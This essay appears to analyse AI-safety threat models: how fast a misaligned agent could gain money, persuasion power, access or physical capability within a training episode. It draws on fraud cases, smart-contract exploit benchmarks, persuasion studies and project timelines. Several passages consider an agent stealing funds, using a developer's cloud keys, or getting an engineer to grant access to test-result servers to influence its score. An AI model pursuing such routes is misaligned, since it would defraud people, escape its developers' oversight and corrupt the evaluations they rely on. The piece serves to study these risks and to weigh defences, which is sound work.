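Some kinds of access are valuable only if they last. Spies who want to read four months of a ministry's messages have to stay in its network for four months, however quickly they break in. In Mandiant's espionage cases, attackers remained unnoticed for a median of 122 days. One kind of hidden access, on network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't monitor, lasted nearly 400 days. Companies often keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered such an intruder, they could no longer see how the intruder had got in.

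An attacker may also have to work slowly to stay hidden. An account that opens a thousand files in a minute looks suspicious, and an agent that limits itself to an office worker's pace loses most of its speed advantage. A reward-on-the-episode seeker has less reason than a spy to accept that loss, since it needs to stay hidden only until the episode ends.

Other routes depend on what people do and when. For example, North Korean IT workers get into companies by being hired under false identities, and an applicant can't make an employer hold interviews sooner. Mandiant found that these cases also went unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

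Systems with no connection to an outside network are even harder to reach remotely. Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010 and widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It probably reached the isolated control computers on removable drives that people carried in, and the damage took months. An agent could write code for such an attack more quickly, but it would still have to wait for someone to plug in the drive.

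## How much money can be moved or lost before anyone can stop it?

Faulty trading software has lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, but an agent gains from such a loss only if it ends up with the money and can spend it before the episode ends. Theft usually takes longer, because the thief has to find a weakness and get past the delays and checks that protect the money. Turning a large sum into something useful can take even longer.

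### Losses in under an hour

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a botched software update, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a new type of order set off an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had since moved the code that kept count, so the program kept trading. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

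Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Soon after trading began, senior staff saw unusual holdings building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which set off the old program there too.

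The exchanges undid very little of this. The New York Stock Exchange examined trades in about 140 stocks and cancelled those in six. CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012) quotes SEC chair Mary Schapiro as saying that automatic trading halts in individual stocks helped to limit the effect on the market.

Regulators had introduced those halts after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official report. At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Its software aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms passed the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the software sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the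 company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number.

The contracts lost more than 5% of their value in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the Chicago exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon began to recover, though the pause may not have been the only cause. Many individual shares kept falling because other firms' automatic systems had stopped trading, leaving few buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, all at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, so sales at half price were not reversed.

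The automatic control in Chicago acted within minutes of the steepest fall, while Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop their own system. An agent with access like Knight's could cause a similar loss with almost no work or waiting. But the loss would give the agent an advantage only if it had bet on the price changes beforehand or if the victim was an obstacle to it.

### Thefts that nobody can reverse

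An exchange can cancel a trade because it keeps the official record. A blockchain is a record of payments that many independent computers keep together around the clock, with nobody in charge. The computers check new payments in batches, called blocks, and add each block to the end of the record. To undo a payment, most of them would have to agree to discard its block and every later one. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a new block appears every 12 seconds and becomes practically irreversible after about 13 minutes. Some newer blockchains reach that point within a few seconds.

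Stablecoins are tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually a dollar, and some of their issuers can freeze them. A thief who wants ordinary money may also need an exchange that will accept stolen coins.

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, without anyone approving each payment. Beanstalk, a project on Ethereum, let its users change its rules by vote. A two-thirds majority could put an emergency proposal into effect once it was 24 hours old. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* explains how an attacker used this rule in April 2022.

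The attacker filed a proposal that would hand over Beanstalk's assets, waited a day, and then took out a *flash loan* of about $1 billion. A borrower must repay a flash loan within the same transaction or the whole transaction fails, so the lender needs no security. The attacker turned the borrowed money into tokens that carried votes, won more than 78% of the vote, collected the assets and repaid the loan, all in one transaction at 12:24 UTC on April 17.

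*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by Beanstalk's developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million. The developers paused Beanstalk after the alert, but the money was already gone. Three hours after the theft, the attacker moved about $76 million into Tornado Cash, a service that mixes coins from many users to hide where they came from. CertiK estimates the total loss at about $182 million, more than twice what the attacker gained.

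The decisive transaction was nearly instant, but the attack had to begin more than a day earlier, so no agent could have carried out this theft within a four-hour episode, however fast it worked. The 24-hour rule also gave Beanstalk's users time to read the proposal and object, but such a delay speeds up the response only if someone is watching, and nobody stopped the proposal.

### AI agents against copies of real contracts

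Many thefts from smart contracts involve no such wait. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, reported tests of AI agents on 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that exploited it for profit. The agents worked on private copies of the blockchain, so no real money was at risk. With eight attempts each, ten models between them took a simulated $550.1 million from 207 of the contracts.

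The models' training data may have included accounts of some of these attacks, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had robbed after that data ended. Three models succeeded on 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million, but two contracts accounted for 92% of that.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so a thief would have made a profit of $218. Four days later, a real attacker used one of the flaws to take about $1,000. At up to an hour per contract, one agent might need as long as 119 days to search them all, while 2,849 agents working in parallel would need at most an hour.

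Two later studies used newer models. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview had robbed all 12 contracts in an updated version of the test. In June, Huang, Jiang and colleagues used 200 past attacks in *CyberChainBench* and told the agents which function was flawed and what type of flaw it had.

| Study | Targets | Simulated takings | Cost of running the agents |
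|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 405 contracts that attackers had robbed | $550.1 million | Not reported |
| Xiao and colleagues | 34 of these, robbed after the models' training data ended | $4.6 million | Not reported |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2,849 contracts with no known flaws | $3,694 | $3,476 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 contracts robbed in 2026 | $35 million | Not reported |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 past attacks, with the flaw's location given | $57.4 million | About $480 |

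The third row is closest to a real thief's position, because a thief doesn't know in advance which contracts have a flaw. The amount taken there is tiny compared with the other rows. A newer model would probably find more, but the millions in the other rows come from contracts that somebody had already shown could be robbed.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at stealing funds from contracts with flaws taken from security audits, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. But *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that when five agents tried 22 real incidents, with six hours for each, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents often failed to assemble the sequence of loans, approvals and trades that an attack required. Xiao and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts and gave agents useful details about each contract, which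 may partly explain their better results. The failure may also not reflect what the best models can do now, since Mythos Preview's 12 out of 12 came two months later.

The simulations also made attacks easier than they would be on a live blockchain. In Xiao and colleagues' test, an agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, which on Ethereum would have been worth billions of dollars. Flash loans could replace some of that money, but only within a single transaction. In the simulations, no owner could pause a contract, and no rival could copy the agent's transaction and execute it first.

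Time was not the main obstacle to past attacks. Huang and colleagues used an AI model to rate how hard each one was. By its estimate, a person could write the attack program in two hours or less in 89% of cases. An agent working at six times human speed would do two hours of this work in 20 minutes.

### A bank theft that took a year

The theft from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 was much slower. The bank kept dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and hackers whom the FBI links to North Korea tried to steal $951 million of them. The Daily Star's *The billion-dollar hit job* reports that the hackers had chosen the bank by January 2015 and had hidden access to its network by March. In May, somebody opened accounts under false names at a bank in the Philippines. It took the hackers until late January 2016 to reach the computers that sent payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging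 network that banks use for international transfers.

The hackers sent 35 payment orders in less than seven and a half hours, starting on the evening of Thursday, February 4. The New York Fed at first rejected all 35 because of formatting errors, according to Reuters (2016), but it paid some of them when the hackers tried again.

| What happened to the $951 million | Amount |
|---|---|
| The New York Fed never paid it | $850 million |
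| A bank in Sri Lanka stopped it | $20 million |
| It reached the Philippines and Bangladesh later recovered it | About $18 million by 2018 |
| It reached the Philippines and was still missing in 2018 | About $63 million |

The thieves kept less than 7% of the money they tried to transfer, but the loss was this small partly because of luck. The Sri Lankan bank became suspicious because an order misspelled "Foundation". At the Fed, the word "Jupiter" in the Philippine branch's name raised the most concern because it matched the name of an unrelated oil tanker and shipping company. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case told Reuters journalists Das and Spicer that it was a "total fluke" that the Fed had not paid the whole sum.

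The hackers had also slowed the response. The weekend in Bangladesh falls on Friday and Saturday, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT terminal had stopped working, probably because the hackers had disabled it. American Banker reports that staff therefore did not see some of the Fed's questions until 1:30 a.m. New York time. On February 9, the Philippine bank released the money to the thieves even though Bangladesh had asked it to stop the payments.

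The transfers were quick, and payments through the Fed's own system are often final as soon as a bank sends them. An AI agent might have needed far less than a year for the break-in. But it would still have needed accounts to receive the money, and the thieves took until the fifth day after the first order to withdraw it. Even that last stage took much longer than the training attempts at Alibaba.

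### How delays and checks protect money

A *settlement delay* is the time between agreeing to a payment and the money changing hands. Someone who sells shares in the United States normally gets the cash one business day later. An agent that profited from trading at noon therefore couldn't withdraw the money that afternoon, and the broker would have until the next day to notice something odd and freeze the account.

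Transfer limits spread a theft over many days. If an agent wants to move a sum *M* through *k* accounts, and each account can send at most *q* a day, the number of days it needs is

$$\text{days} = \left\lceil \frac{M}{k\,q} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Moving $1 million through one account with a limit of $10,000 takes 100 days. With 100 accounts it takes one day, but then the agent needs 100 accounts. Identity checks make those slow to get, because each needs a name and documents that will satisfy a bank. Such checks can fail, as the false names in the Philippines show, and an agent could instead use accounts that other people have already opened.

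Trading halts shorten the response time. Under the rule adopted after the flash crash, trading in a stock stopped automatically for five minutes if its price changed by 10% within five minutes. The response began almost at once, and people then had time to check what was wrong. If software had enforced Knight's $2 million limit, it could likewise have stopped the firm's system almost immediately. Instead, staff had to notice the breach themselves, using a tool that didn't display the limit.

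Some of these delays are getting shorter because customers want faster payments. Since October 2025, for example, banks in the euro area have had to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds. When a payment can no longer wait for a person to review it, the checks have to be automatic.

### What an agent can buy within an hour

An agent can almost instantly create a blockchain wallet to hold money. A wallet is little more than a secret key and an address that software calculates from it, and creating one requires no identity check. Companies are also making it easier for agents to pay for things. In 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase released a standard that lets a program pay for a web service in stablecoins, and Visa and Mastercard announced ways for agents to pay with a customer's card. OpenAI expects agents' stablecoin payments to grow. It is less clear how much money people will let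 agents control.

Computing power is probably the most useful thing an agent could buy quickly. A cloud company can rent it a machine within minutes, and model providers sell tokens as soon as an account has credit. At about $8.75 an hour, the average in Lyu and colleagues' study, $1 million would pay for about 114,000 hours of agent work.

The agent couldn't use all of this in an hour, however, because of providers' rate limits. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price, an account limited to 500,000 output tokens a minute can spend only $600 an hour on output, so the agent would need nearly 1,700 such accounts to spend $1 million in an hour. Renting chips directly is limited by supply. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the $35 million from Mythos Preview's simulated thefts would pay for almost 12 million of them for an hour, far more than any provider has free. Cloud companies also often restrict how many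 chips a new customer can rent until staff approve more.

An agent that finds a key to its developer's cloud account can rent machines at once without stealing money first, because the developer has already passed the identity checks and arranged higher limits. The bill may not arrive until the end of the month. If the agent pays with somebody else's card instead, the bank may reverse the payment weeks later, after the agent has used the machines.

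Hiring people online is almost as quick for small jobs. An agent could use websites that offer tasks lasting a few minutes to pay many people to label images, check facts or look at something a program can't access. Finding a specialist takes longer because both sides want to know who they're dealing with. Even a specialist who starts at once works at human speed, so a job that takes two days won't help an agent whose episode ends in three hours.

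Larger purchases depend on construction or on other people's consent. A new data centre takes months or years to build, and the buyer has to wait for it to be connected to the power grid. Buying a large company usually requires the approval of its board or shareholders. In the United States, the buyer usually also has to notify the competition authorities and wait 30 days. An agent could buy shares on the stock market in seconds, but this would not let it repeat the Beanstalk attack. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* traces that theft to Beanstalk counting the votes people held at that instant. Companies normally fix the list of shareholders who can vote days or weeks before a meeting, so shares bought after that carry no votes at the meeting.

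## Which kinds of influence over people work in minutes, and which need longer?

An agent that can't buy what it needs may be able to persuade someone to provide it. A ten-minute conversation can change some people's opinions or get them to sign a petition, and an employee who believes a false message may send millions of dollars before checking whether the message is real. Lasting trust and loyalty take weeks or longer to build, because people want to see how someone behaves over time. But an agent may not have to wait if people already trust it.

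### Fast writers and slow readers

People read, think and reply at their own pace, however fast the agent is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set up text conversations about politics that typically had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. At 240 words a minute, a person needs over seven minutes to read six such replies, and spends most of the remaining time thinking and typing. A model ten times as fast would shorten the conversation by less than six seconds.

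Writing faster than a human did help the AI, though. Champion debaters took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. When the researchers made the AI write equally short replies at that pace, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The test changed length and speed together, so it can't separate their effects. The AI's advantage probably came from how much information it could give, and extra speed adds almost nothing once the AI writes faster than the person reads.

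Parallel copies help much more, because each person can talk to a different copy. A canvasser who talks to one person at a time would need 146 eight-hour days to hold 10,000 seven-minute conversations. About 1,200 copies could hold them all in an hour if everyone were available.

### What a short conversation does to opinions

Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure what people say they believe before and after a conversation. In an influential early experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave each of them evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, although people rarely give up such theories. The AI was arguing for the truth, however, and might have been less persuasive arguing for a false belief.

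In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 AI models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, agreement rose by 9.4 points on average, and by an estimated 15.9 points with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. With that combination, about 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point, so an agent with only minutes to persuade people would lose little by not researching them first.

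People seem harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. AIhub describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The conversation took about six minutes, and the effect was roughly four times that of an average political advert, according to AEI, an American think tank. A shift of that size would still leave most voters favouring the same candidate.

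The 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how far AI and skilled people could shift opinions. Its 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person.

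Yet chatbots were no more persuasive than good videos in two experiments with more than 10,000 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than a three-minute video of a teacher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models might beat the videos, but watching a video also takes less time than talking to a chatbot.

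### From opinions to actions

An agent usually needs people to act, and a change of opinion is a poor guide to whether they will. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Seven-minute conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with conversations about something unrelated.

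How much a combination of model and instructions changed opinions had almost no relation to how many extra signatures it produced, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations in the first experiment. Giving people many facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but in the second experiment it produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies tested. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An agent with little time would therefore do better to look for people who already agree with it than to try to convert opponents.

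AI also did well at raising small sums of money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with professional canvassers.

The results were worse when people had more to give up. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers throughout. On the first day of contact, the share who repaid was 18 percentage points lower among those who spoke to the AI. Human callers took over the AI's cases on day six, but a small gap in repayments remained a year later. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise made to an AI than one made to a person.

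These were voice systems from around 2021, and today's would surely converse better. But that may not fix the problem if people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

Most of the effects shrank over time, as the table shows.

| What the study measured | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | Down about 20% | Still present after 2 months |
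| Support for an immigration policy (Chen and colleagues) | Up about 13 points | Up about 5 points after 5 weeks |
| Political opinions (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | Up 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Political opinions (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | Up 12.9 points | Up 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Donations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | Up 21 pence out of £1 | Nothing detectable after about 4.5 months |

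For an agent whose episode ends the same evening, only the middle column matters.

### How many people an agent could reach

Almost all of these participants were taking part in paid surveys, so somebody had already secured their attention. An agent would have to find people willing to talk. If it contacts *N* people, a share *r* of them have a proper conversation, and the conversation raises the share who act by *e*, the number of extra people who act is

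$$A = N \cdot r \cdot e$$

Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) gives a realistic value for *r*. It reports that a campaign group's AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million voters and that over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. If each reply led to a conversation as effective as those in the second petition experiment (*e* = 0.197), the result would be about 1,970 extra signatures.

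That is probably far too high, because many people who reply send only a message or two. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes a partner at another texting company who says that 10 to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. At 15%, there would be 1,500 conversations of that length.

| People contacted | Share who have a proper conversation | Conversations | Extra signatures |
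|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million by text | 0.9% (everyone who replies) | 10,000 | 1,970 |
| 1.1 million by text | 0.14% (15% of those who reply) | 1,500 | about 300 |
| 10,000 who have already opened a chat | 100% | 10,000 | 1,970 |

Online adverts had a similar response rate. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta, which owns Facebook, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing it to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes.

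Running the model cost them only about five cents per conversation, or $500 for 10,000. Getting people's attention is harder. An agent would need a list of phone numbers and an account that can send a million messages, and many recipients would not look at their phones until the evening. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also expect online services to tighten their identity checks as AI improves.

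A few hundred signatures would rarely improve an agent's score, because most scores come from software or a few people. They could if an online vote determined the score.

### One person who can grant what the agent needs

If a person grades the agent's work, the agent already has an audience. The persuasion experiments are worrying here because participants' belief that a persuader had lied barely correlated (0.05) with how many of its claims were false. A grader with time to check the work is in a much stronger position than those participants, who could only judge how convincing the persuader sounded.

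Outside training, a fraud against Arup, a British design and engineering firm, shows how much one employee can give away. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, saying he had to carry out a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to police statements in Hong Kong Free Press (2024), everyone else on the call was a fake that the criminals had made from YouTube video and audio.

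Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, the South China Morning Post reports. They totaled HK$200 million ($25.6 million). Police received a report of the fraud on January 29, when all the money was already gone.

The average transfer was about $1.7 million, so even one within an episode would give the agent a large sum, if it could then spend the money. Parallel copies would suit this kind of fraud because each could play a different colleague on the call. But the agent would still have to wait for the employee to read the message and join, and it would need bank accounts to receive the money. A company also has a simple defense, which is to make staff call the real executive on a known number before they pay. This check takes a few minutes and works however fast or persuasive the fake call is.

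### A false report that moved markets for five minutes

A single message can also reach a huge audience at once if it comes from a source people already believe. At 1:07 p.m. New York time on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured, according to ABC News Radio's *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The Dow Jones share index fell by about 143 points, or 1%, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013).

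The Associated Press (2013) reported that the news agency published a denial at 1:12 and that shares, bonds and oil were back near their earlier prices by about 1:13. Twitter suspended the account only after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, so the market had recovered while people were still spreading the false message.

Part of the audience was software, which helps explain why prices moved before most people could have checked the story. According to a comment in Carrier Management (2013), the blame lies with high-frequency traders, whose programs cancel orders in response to a single tweet. The denial worked quickly because reporters at the White House could see that nothing had exploded. A false claim about a bank's secret losses would be much harder to disprove in five minutes.

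The hoax AP tweet took little time to write, but its effect depended on the reputation and nearly two million followers (DW, *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*) that the agency had built up over many years. The hackers gained both at once by taking over the agency's account. They had to get access first, and MPR News mentions earlier attempts to trick the agency's staff into giving it away.

### Why trust and loyalty take longer

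A company might give a new supplier large orders only after six months of punctual deliveries. Those six months are part of the waiting time, *D*. An agent running parallel copies could begin a thousand such relationships in an afternoon, but each would still need six months of deliveries before the large orders came.

Several studies have followed chatbot users for weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier five-week study in which active users became more attached to a chatbot but not more dependent on it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) also found no rise in emotional dependence from week to week, on average. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were somewhat more dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, so the dependence may have caused the longer use.

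So the average effects are modest even after several weeks. They are also effects on how people feel, and someone can be fond of a chatbot without being willing to break a rule for it.

Building an organised following takes even longer. An agent could create many accounts and publish thousands of posts within an hour, but it can't make people read them, let alone act on them repeatedly. The fading effects in the persuasion experiments suggest that the agent would have to keep talking to its followers to keep their support. Other people also decide when elections and job interviews take place.

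### When people already trust the assistant

Many people already rely on AI assistants for advice, which weakens the argument that trust takes too long to build in a short episode, because that argument assumes the agent starts as a stranger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes voters who use AI assistants as nonpartisan researchers, and cites a case in which Claude recommended a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. These people start the conversation themselves, as in the last row of the reach table, so the assistant can reach them without mass texting.

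Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far a shopping assistant could steer people's choices. They let 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four noticed any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and only about 15% noticed.

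Telling people that the chatbot would promote some products, and labeling each one "Sponsored", lowered the rate only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Warning people that the chatbot is meant to persuade them may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that this made the chatbot less persuasive. One version of the warning quoted the chatbot's actual instructions. An agent pursuing a hidden goal would not volunteer such a warning, so the developer would have to know about the goal to provide one.

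The book experiment involved a small decision, however. Only about a third of participants kept their book when they could have $1 instead, and promotion made no clear difference to that share. The chatbot changed which book people picked without clearly making them value it more. Someone who lets an assistant choose a novel, or even fix a program, may not let it move their savings.

A single agent would also find it hard to use people's trust in an assistant on a large scale, because each instance normally talks only to its own user. To steer thousands of people, it would need many other instances to pursue the same aim, or it would have to break in and change the instructions they all receive. During training, it may have no contact with the public at all.

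But it may have contact with the developer's staff, who are better placed to affect its score. Suppose an engineer has approved 200 harmless requests from earlier versions of a model over several months. A new version asks for access to the server that stores test results, and the engineer approves it in ten seconds. For routine requests like this, the trust can already be in place when the episode begins, so the approval adds only ten seconds to the agent's lead time. Requiring a second person to examine any request involving the scores would restore some of the delay, unless that person approved it just as quickly.

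## Which kinds of power cannot be rushed?

Most waits are longer than an engineer's ten-second approval. Cells take days to grow and chip factories take years to build, however fast an agent thinks. Researchers disagree about how much of this waiting a clever enough agent could avoid. An agent might also skip the wait by taking over something that people have already built.

### What a faster mind has to wait for

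Some delays come from physical processes. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so growing a billion from one cell takes 30 doublings, or about a month. A million copies of an agent can't make a cell divide sooner, but better planning can shorten the wait. Starting with a thousand cells saves ten days, and if bacteria are suitable for the work, ones that double every 20 minutes would reach a billion in ten hours.

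Other waits are queues for scarce equipment. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it ships a few dozen a year. Extra copies of an agent don't add machines, but the agent can reduce the delay by ordering early or changing its design to use a more common machine. It could also buy or steal a place in the queue, which wouldn't be possible if the wait came from a physical limit.

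Experiments take longest when each result decides what to try next. Suppose an agent wants to find the lowest of 1,000 temperature settings at which a reaction works, and each test takes a week. If it runs *k* tests at once, every round narrows the range by a factor of *k* + 1, so for *N* settings it needs

$$\text{rounds} = \left\lceil \frac{\log N}{\log (k+1)} \right\rceil$$

Running one test at a time takes ten weeks, running nine at a time takes three, and running 999 at a time takes one. More copies help only if there is equipment for each of them, and even then the search can't take less than a week. A good plan can cut the number of rounds, but not when a result raises a question nobody had thought of.

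Procedures that need other people's consent can move quickly when those people want them to. During a banking crisis, the US Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day, March 9, 1933, and President Roosevelt signed it that evening. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Copies of an agent could lobby every member of a parliament at once, and an agent could prepare a text before a crisis comes, but neither tactic can force a majority to agree or shorten a notice period that the law requires. Slow procedures also delay defenders. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI may force societies to make decisions much faster than their institutions were designed to.

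### How long large projects take

The table compares how long some projects took with a rough lower limit, meaning the time they might take if nobody had to wait for money, permits or deliveries. The factory times come from Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

| Project | Time taken | Rough lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, from design to US authorisation | 11 months | 6 weeks, plus time for enough infections |
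| TSMC's first Arizona chip plant, from groundbreaking to volume production | About 3.5 years | Unknown, but making the chips alone takes about 3 months |
| xAI's first Colossus data centre | 122 days | About 19 days with the building, power and chips ready |
| Training the AI model DeepSeek-V3 | About 54 days | Perhaps 6 days |
| A new robot factory | 6–9 months in China, over 2 years in most Western countries | Unknown |
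| The EU's AI Act | Over 3 years | A day, if everyone agreed |

Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so designing it faster would have saved almost no time. The doses were four weeks apart, and the main trial counted infections only from two weeks after the second. A larger trial would have collected enough infections sooner, but it would still have had to wait out those six weeks. The US regulator also wanted about two months of safety data after the last dose, a delay set by people rather than biology. Most medical research is slower. Experiments on animals can take months and those on people often take years, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay by the head of Anthropic.

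An advanced chip goes through hundreds of production steps in order and spends much of those three months waiting between machines. A factory can rush an urgent batch past the others, but not every batch. At Colossus, xAI saved time by using an existing factory building and bringing in its own generators.

Training a model is also a chain of steps, since each adjustment to the weights starts from the previous one. DeepSeek-V3 needed roughly 240,000 adjustments at about 20 seconds each. If more chips cut each adjustment to two seconds, training would take less than six days. Beyond some point, extra chips stop speeding up training, just as they stop speeding up a model's writing. A better method might need fewer adjustments, so planning could save more time than adding chips.

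Denain and Rivière find that refitting an existing car plant to make robots takes six to ten months in the United States, while building a new plant takes two years or more. Installing and tuning the production line takes more effort than putting up the building. The supply of parts would also limit production. Humanoid robots need precision gears called reducers at their joints, and the world's entire output would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. That is about 30 times as many as companies made in 2025, so at first the lack of factories would limit production more than the supply of gears.

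### Can thinking replace experiments?

Amodei imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He argues that extra intelligence would help little when something else is scarce, just as hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that is short of planes. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. He therefore rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within seconds or days.

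Amodei is optimistic about slightly longer periods. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei thinks better researchers could make discoveries like this at least ten times as fast. He also thinks many of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so copies of an AI could pursue them at the same time.

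Laws and trial rules mainly slow down an AI that respects them, as Amodei acknowledges. A misaligned AI that ignored them wouldn't have to wait for the regulator, but it would still have to wait for a patient's body to respond.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, expects a fast mind to need far fewer observations. In his short story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), people discover they live in a simulation run by slow and not very clever aliens. With years to study each piece of data, they work out the aliens' physics from a few images. They then break into the aliens' computers, send designs to laboratories, and persuade someone to mix vials that arrive in the mail. The mixture produces tiny machines that build better machines. All of this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people, so the people live about 60 billion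 times as fast.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used very little of the information in the data he had. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

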